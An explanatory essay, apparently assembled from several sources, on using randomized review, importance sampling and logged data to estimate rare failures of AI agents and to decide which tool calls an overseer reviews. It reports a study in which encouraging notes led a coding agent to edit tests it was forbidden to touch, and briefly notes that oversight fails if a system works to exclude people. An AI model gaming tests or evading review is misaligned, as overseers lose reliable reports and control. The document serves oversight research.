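When an analyst can run the agent in a simulator, they can reduce the number of trials by using importance sampling to choose which situations to test, instead of to reweight past actions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor of failure on earlier, weaker versions of an agent, which failed more often, and used it to pick starting situations for testing the final version. They weighted each result by the situation's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which keeps the estimated failure rate unbiased. Sampling in proportion to p(x)·√f(x) gives the lowest variance, where p(x) is the normal frequency of situation x and f(x) is the agent's chance of failure in it. The same square-root rule describes the best log for binary outcomes.

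Suppose 1 percent of tickets involve a database without a backup, and disasters are possible only on those. Testing the agent on 300 such tickets without a disaster shows that its disaster rate on them is below 1 percent, and therefore below one in 10,000 overall. Testing on randomly chosen tickets would take 30,000 to show the same. In simulated driving and humanoid control, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than with random testing.

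How much guided testing helps depends on the predictor. If the final agent also fails in a way that its weaker versions never did, guided testing may seldom visit the relevant situations. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, as long as every situation has some chance of being selected, but most evaluations would miss that failure and underestimate the failure rate. The method also needs a simulator that can reproduce the disaster.

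### Estimating rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies similar ideas to language models. It estimates the probability that a small model produces a particular token on random inputs, when that probability is too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling methods search for inputs that lead to the token and correct for the search with importance weights. Extrapolation methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to its tail. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

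A released model receives far more queries than it was tested on. To account for this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behavior, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the team could extrapolate it to as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. The forecast assumes that this pattern continues and that users' queries resemble the test queries.

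*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's plans, describes how ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from a model's weights, without a single sample in which the model behaves catastrophically. One algorithm already estimates the average output of a simple neural network more efficiently than sampling does. But its accuracy is averaged over randomly chosen weights, and training gives real models structure that random weights lack. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, but according to the account, its researchers don't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to use it. They have also spent very little time on realistic inputs.

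All three lines of work estimate how often a model would take some kind of action, but not what the action would cause. Calculating the probability of a disaster requires both: multiply the probability of each action in each situation by the probability that it causes a disaster there, then add up the results. If an agent writes a particular deletion command once in a million tickets, and half of those commands permanently destroy data, the command causes a disaster once in two million tickets. A method for rare outputs could estimate how often the agent writes the command, but not how often the command destroys data. The method also needs someone to specify the dangerous output beforehand, which is hard when the command looks routine. An agent might run the same cleanup command a thousand times a day and lose data only on the one server where the backups share a folder with the temporary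 files.

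## What an overseer of AI agents can use it for

Off-policy evaluation suits an overseer's choices much better than an agent's. An agent can write almost any command, but its overseer can usually only review the command or let it through. Both options come up constantly, and an overseer who picks between them at random knows the exact probability of each, so nobody has to calculate how likely the agent was to write a particular command.

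### Judging a rule for when to review

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which a customer-support agent looks up accounts and changes orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent, GPT-5 nano, proposed a tool call, there was a 50% chance that a second model, GPT-6 Luna, would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Otherwise, the call ran unreviewed. The researchers collected 2,280 runs, ten for each of 228 tasks, and recorded whether each run succeeded.

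Importance sampling would discard nearly all of this data. If every run had ten proposals, a run would match a given review rule at every step with probability 1/1,024, so only about two of the 2,280 runs would contribute to the estimate.

An overseer can avoid the problem by estimating how much reviewing one kind of call helps if all later calls are still assigned to review by coin flip. Then only the current decision needs a weight, and that weight is 2. The researchers estimate the difference between reviewing and not reviewing with a doubly robust estimator, which is unbiased because they know the review probabilities.

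A review rule affects every decision in a run, so evaluating one takes more. Let rₜ be 1 if the coin sent call t to review and 0 if it didn't, and let r*ₜ be what the rule would have done. Let bₜ be the average amount that reviewing call t adds to the final outcome when the rule governs all later calls. The rule's value is

V = E[ Y + Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)·bₜ ].

A run's score under the rule is its real outcome, plus the effect of every review the rule would have added, minus the effect of every review it would have skipped. For example, if the rule reviews only order changes, and a successful run had a lookup that was reviewed because of the coin flip (effect 0.01) and an order change that was not (effect of review 0.08), the run's score is 1 − 0.01 + 0.08 = 1.07.

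The coin also lets the analyst estimate the effects of reviews. Once the analyst has removed the current review's effect from the outcome and adjusted for later reviews, what remains should be unrelated to how the coin fell. The analyst uses g-estimation to find the effects that make this true. This method doesn't multiply weights together, so it can handle long runs.

In exchange, it assumes that the effects have a particular form. Sawarni and colleagues model bₜ as a weighted sum of 24 recorded features, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed, with separate coefficients for four stages of the task. If the benefit of a review also depends on something else, such as how ambiguous the customer's request was, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many runs there are, even if the reviews are randomized.

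The researchers therefore checked the method against real execution. They ran nine rules for 456 new episodes each, with each rule reviewing one kind of call and letting everything else through. By both methods, all nine rules beat never reviewing. For eight of the nine, the directly measured gain fell inside the 95 percent interval estimated from the log. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because a wide interval can easily contain the measured gain, and a success rate from 456 episodes has a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points. Still, the method reduces the number of new episodes needed. Testing nine rules directly took more than 4,000 episodes, and a tenth would take another 456, while the same logged runs can be used to evaluate many more rules.

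The estimates also suggest which actions are worth reviewing. For GPT-5 nano, review helped when the agent canceled orders or changed the items in them, but its effect on payment changes was unclear. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect overall but helped when the agent looked up account details. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of tool calls. Reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect, so they recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial.

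They used the same design to find out when an agent is easiest to corrupt. A coding agent had up to six attempts at each problem and was told not to edit the tests. After each failed attempt, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or one encouraging it to break that rule. The encouraging note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. An overseer with little time could watch such an agent most closely near the end of a task.

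All these calls ran in test environments, and in the retail test another language model played the customer. In a live system, tails means executing whatever the agent proposed. A company can still use the design if it always reviews dangerous calls and flips the coin only for the rest. It can then use the log to estimate results for any rule that also reviews every dangerous call, but not for a rule that lets some of them run without review.

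The coin can also be biased. Suppose the ticket agent's own fixes (action B) succeed 94 percent of the time with review and 90 percent without. With 1,000 proposals and a fair coin, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the coin lets only one proposal in ten through unreviewed, the standard error rises to 3.1 points.

### Screening candidates before a limited trial

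Off-policy estimates can also help choose which new agents are worth testing. The best evidence from industry comes from the payments company Adyen, which has far more data than most overseers will have. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes a system that adjusts payment requests so that banks are more likely to authorize them. Adyen normally compared versions of this system with A/B tests, which split live traffic between them at random, but 58 percent of these tests were inconclusive. Egg compared the results of tests completed over a year with off-policy estimates from logged data.

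Importance sampling and its self-normalized version had correlations above 0.8 with the live results in every week. The direct method's correlation was consistently negative, and the doubly robust estimator's was close to zero. Egg had expected importance sampling to do worse because the weights were large. He suggests that the outcome model was poor and that importance sampling did well because there was so much data, since its variance mostly disappeared above a million transactions. Few companies have a million comparable actions by an AI agent. A high correlation also doesn't show how far off the individual estimates were.

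Egg concludes that off-policy evaluation should come before live tests, not replace them. Adyen worries more about discarding a good version than about passing a bad one, since the A/B test will catch a bad one. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can delete data, because a bad version may do damage during the trial. An overseer can be lenient about performance when screening versions, but should be strict about harm and keep irreversible actions out of the trial.

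A screen can also reject good candidates. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), which concerns systems that choose push notifications, warns against checking only whether the average outcome differs between actions. Suppose action A solves 80 percent of the tickets in each half of a set, while action B solves 95 percent of the first half and 65 percent of the second. The check would find no difference because both average 80 percent, but an agent that used B only on the first half would solve 87.5 percent of all tickets.

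Alves and colleagues test the highest-ranked policies in a simulator before the live trial. They know the simulator's true success probabilities, so they can check the ranking safely, but only for simulated cases. Off-policy methods are also useful during the trial. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that reweighting can make the comparison much more precise when the two versions often make the same choices. When their choices don't usefully overlap, the estimator reduces to the ordinary difference in averages.

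### An alarm for unfamiliar proposals

Poor coverage makes an estimate unreliable, but detecting it is still useful to an overseer. If the old agent would almost never have taken the proposed action in this situation, past outcomes are a poor guide to that action, and the proposal needs another kind of scrutiny. An overseer can check coverage for a whole policy with the average weight, the raw effective sample size or the coverage diagnostic for text. For a single proposal, the closest equivalents are the old agent's probability of taking that kind of action and the number of similar cases in the log.

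The alarm doesn't show whether a proposal is bad. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, it also went off for a policy that had really improved. Blocking every unfamiliar proposal would therefore block some of the best ones, so it makes more sense to send unfamiliar proposals to an engineer or try them on a copy of the system.

The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence than a warning, because a routine command can be destructive in an unusual situation. The measure has to include the situation as well as the command, and even then it can only use recorded features.

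### Keeping a usable log

To use its log for off-policy evaluation later, a company has to save three things when the agent acts: the probability of the choice, everything the agent and any reviewer had read, and enough detail to link the action to its outcome. Most of Adyen's records had no usable action probabilities, because its models predicted whether each payment would succeed and the system normally took the best option. Egg therefore had to rely on the traffic where the system had chosen at random.

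Sawarni and colleagues fixed each proposal before assigning it to review, so the assignment couldn't influence what the agent proposed. When a language model failed to write a hostile note in the coding test, the software substituted a prepared one and kept the original assignment in the record. The record should also keep the original assignment when a busy reviewer skips a call that the coin had sent to review. If the company relabeled that call as unreviewed, the comparison would no longer be random, because reviewers may be busiest when tickets are hardest.

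The safest way to randomize is to choose only among actions that the overseer would have accepted. If an engineer would be content with either A or B for a ticket, choosing between them at random does little harm and gives both actions support in the logged data.

Douglas and colleagues show that when a company knows nothing about future candidates or success rates, logging every acceptable action equally often minimizes the worst-case error. A company with several candidates in mind can do better. Suppose actions A and B succeed equally often, and one candidate in ten always chooses B while the other nine always choose A. The candidates choose B 10 percent of the time on average, but the average variance is lowest when the log uses B on 25 percent of tickets. The optimal share depends on the average *squared* probability, which gives extra weight to actions that some candidate chooses often.

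If the company has only rough estimates of the success rates, it should pull them towards their average before designing the log, because using the noisy estimates unadjusted increases the variance. When the ideal design is impractical, Douglas and colleagues suggest favoring the actions that currently look best while still sometimes choosing the others, with one setting to control the balance.

These designs are meant to produce accurate estimates, which can conflict with safety. If the analyst scores a disaster as 1 and everything else as 0, the square-root rule for the best log gives more weight to actions with high disaster rates, so a system following it would take the most dangerous actions more often than the target policy would.

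### Limiting the harm from data collection

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, address this conflict by giving each action a cost c(x, a) as well as an outcome. For single decisions, their method finds the logging policy with the lowest variance that also satisfies

E_μ[c(x, a)] ≤ (1 + ε)·E_π[c(x, a)]

in every situation. With ε = 0, collecting the data costs no more on average than running the target policy π. The estimate is also at least as precise, because π itself satisfies the limit and the method would choose it if nothing better existed. For sequences, they apply the same idea step by step, working back from the end.

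In a simulated grid, an earlier method that ignored cost was slightly more accurate per episode than the new method. But each of its episodes cost 1.6 times as much as an episode of the target policy, compared with about 0.85 times for the new method. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method matched the accuracy of 1,000 episodes of the target policy at 43 to 75 percent of the cost.

The limit is a problem for an overseer because it is relative to the target policy, so a dangerous target policy permits a dangerous log. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because an absolute one may be impossible to meet. Suppose deleting and rebuilding a table (action C) permanently destroys a customer's data once in 100 uses, and the proposed agent would use C on 10 percent of tickets. If A and B are harmless, the limit with ε = 0 allows C on 10 percent of logged tickets. A log of 1,000 tickets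 could then include up to 100 uses of C, which would destroy one customer's data on average.

The method also can't leave C out unless C's average outcome is known to be zero, because it otherwise requires support for C. It is therefore a good way to reduce the cost of an already acceptable evaluation, but not to make an unacceptable one acceptable.

### Counterfactual oversight

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different use of randomization. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes a system whose behavior depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. Christiano explains the mechanism in *human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that might come up heads only 0.001 percent of the time. On heads, it consults a person, who can take a long time to answer. Whatever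 the result, the system predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. The answers are used to train the predictor, and many similar systems can share them.

Christiano's scheme and the Stanford design both give a random subset of decisions full scrutiny, but for different purposes. In the Stanford tests, random selection determines whether a review can change what happens next, and the researchers estimate how reviews affect real outcomes. In Christiano's scheme, the system acts on its prediction whether or not a decision is selected, so the selection adds no risk. It provides a fair sample of human judgments for checking and improving the predictor.

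Predicting a person's judgment gives an overseer a prediction about each proposal before it runs, which an average can't provide. It also works for actions that nobody has taken, since a person can object to deleting a table without seeing it deleted. However, if the person overlooks a danger, a perfect predictor of that person will overlook it too. Christiano points out that with a strong predictor, the remaining failures are ones that human oversight would also have allowed.

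Random review seldom catches rare proposals. If an agent proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 decisions and a person reviews a random one in 100,000, the person will see such a command about once in a billion decisions. An overseer can make review more likely for suspicious proposals and correct the averages later with importance weights. Christiano acknowledges that any kind of oversight fails if the system is able and motivated to exclude people from it.

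### The riskiest actions are the ones nobody may log

The main objection to relying on logs is that they only contain outcomes of actions that were taken. Nobody should let an agent delete a customer's only database to improve an estimate, so logs are likely to have the least evidence about the actions that worry an overseer most. Better estimators don't solve this problem. All the possible solutions use evidence from something other than the action itself, and each needs an assumption about how that evidence relates to the action.

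The most convincing substitute for an action is a reversible version of it. Instead of deleting a table, the agent could rename it so that nothing can use it, then wait a week. If nobody misses it, deleting it would probably have been harmless. This produces real outcomes in the real system, but it assumes that any harm would appear within the week, so it would miss the harm of deleting a table needed only for the annual accounts. Trying the action on a small table assumes that size doesn't matter, which the company can partly check by moving to larger ones. Some actions, such as publishing a password, have no reversible version.

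The company can run the full action in a simulator or on a copy of the database, assuming the copy responds as the original would. It can partly test this assumption by running logged A and B actions on the copy and comparing the results with the logs. If they agree, the copy is more credible, but it may still be wrong about C, particularly if C does its damage through connections to other systems that the copy lacks. The copy also has to be actually isolated, which wasn't the case in Anthropic's incidents.

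Companies could also share records of incidents. To get a disaster rate from them, an overseer has to assume that other companies' systems are similar and that someone also counted the uneventful uses. Twelve reports of lost data mean a rate of 1.2 percent if there were 1,000 rebuilds, and about one in 83,000 if there were a million. Even if the counts are good, the rate may again be confounded, because operators elsewhere may delete tables mainly when they have reason to think it safe. Incident records are more useful for learning *how* an action goes wrong, so that a reviewer knows what to check.

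The last option is to group the action with others that appear in the log. This requires no extra resources but is the least reliable option, because it assumes that differences within the group don't affect the outcome. If the group is "commands that delete data", most of its members may be deletions of temporary files, and their lack of harm is very weak evidence that deleting a customer's table is safe. A few unusual members may not much affect an estimate of average success, but they may account for nearly all the risk of a disaster.

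### Deciding whether to allow action C

Suppose the agent proposes C for a customer's damaged table on ticket 1,001, and permanent data loss is still scored −100. The log contains no use of C, so C's average score could be anything from −100 to 1. The alarm should go off, and the proposal should go to a reviewer.

The log does have evidence about the alternatives. B has succeeded on 90 percent of tickets and A on 80 percent, which tells the reviewer how safe C has to be. If C solves the ticket whenever it doesn't destroy the data, and p is the probability that it does, its expected score is

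(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p.

This exceeds B's 0.9 only if p is below about one in 1,000. The agent may have proposed C because this ticket is unusual, so the reviewer should look at past tickets with damaged tables if there are enough of them. If neither A nor B could solve this ticket, C would be worth trying at any p below about one in 100.

The overseer can't get p from the log. One way to estimate it is to run C on copies of the table. By the rule of three, showing that p is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The result applies to the real table only if the copies behave like it. An engineer could estimate p more quickly, but few people can reliably tell a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000.

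It's usually easier to make the loss reversible. Suppose the engineer is confident that C destroys the data no more than 2 percent of the time, and that restoring from a backup fails 1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of permanent loss is at most one in 5,000. If an unsolved ticket scores 0 when the data is restored, C's expected score is at least 0.98 − 100 × 0.0002 = 0.96, which is better than B's. The calculation depends heavily on independence, and a backup in the same folder as the table could disappear along with it. The reviewer should therefore first restore the backup on another machine and check that the data is complete.

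If the restored copy is complete, the reviewer can reasonably allow C. The log will then contain its first record of the action, and the company should label that record "C with a tested backup, after review". More records like it could eventually support an estimate for that procedure, but not for an agent that deletes tables without a backup or a review.
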